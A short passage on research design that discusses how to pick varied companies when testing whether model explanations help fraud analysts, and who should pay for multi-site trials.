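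Researchers who can study only a few sites should choose ones that differ in ways likely to matter. To test fraud explanations, they might pick two companies with high fraud rates and two with low rates. In each pair, the model would be more accurate than the analysts at one company and less accurate at the other. The researchers could also use the map by Suresh and colleagues to find workplaces that share a task but differ in what the users know. If explanations helped at all four companies, that would support a broad claim much better than success at four similar retailers. If they helped at only two, the researchers would know that the broad claim was wrong, but they couldn't be sure why the results differed, because companies differ in many ways at once.

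A narrower claim requires no further trials and is enough for the organisation that hosted the study, but the next organisation then has to run its own. That may be reasonable for a retailer with records and analysts, although a trial as small as the second fraud study could easily miss a moderate effect. A company that sells one explanation tool to fifty hospitals can't expect each hospital to run its own trial, so it has the strongest reason to pay for trials in varied settings.
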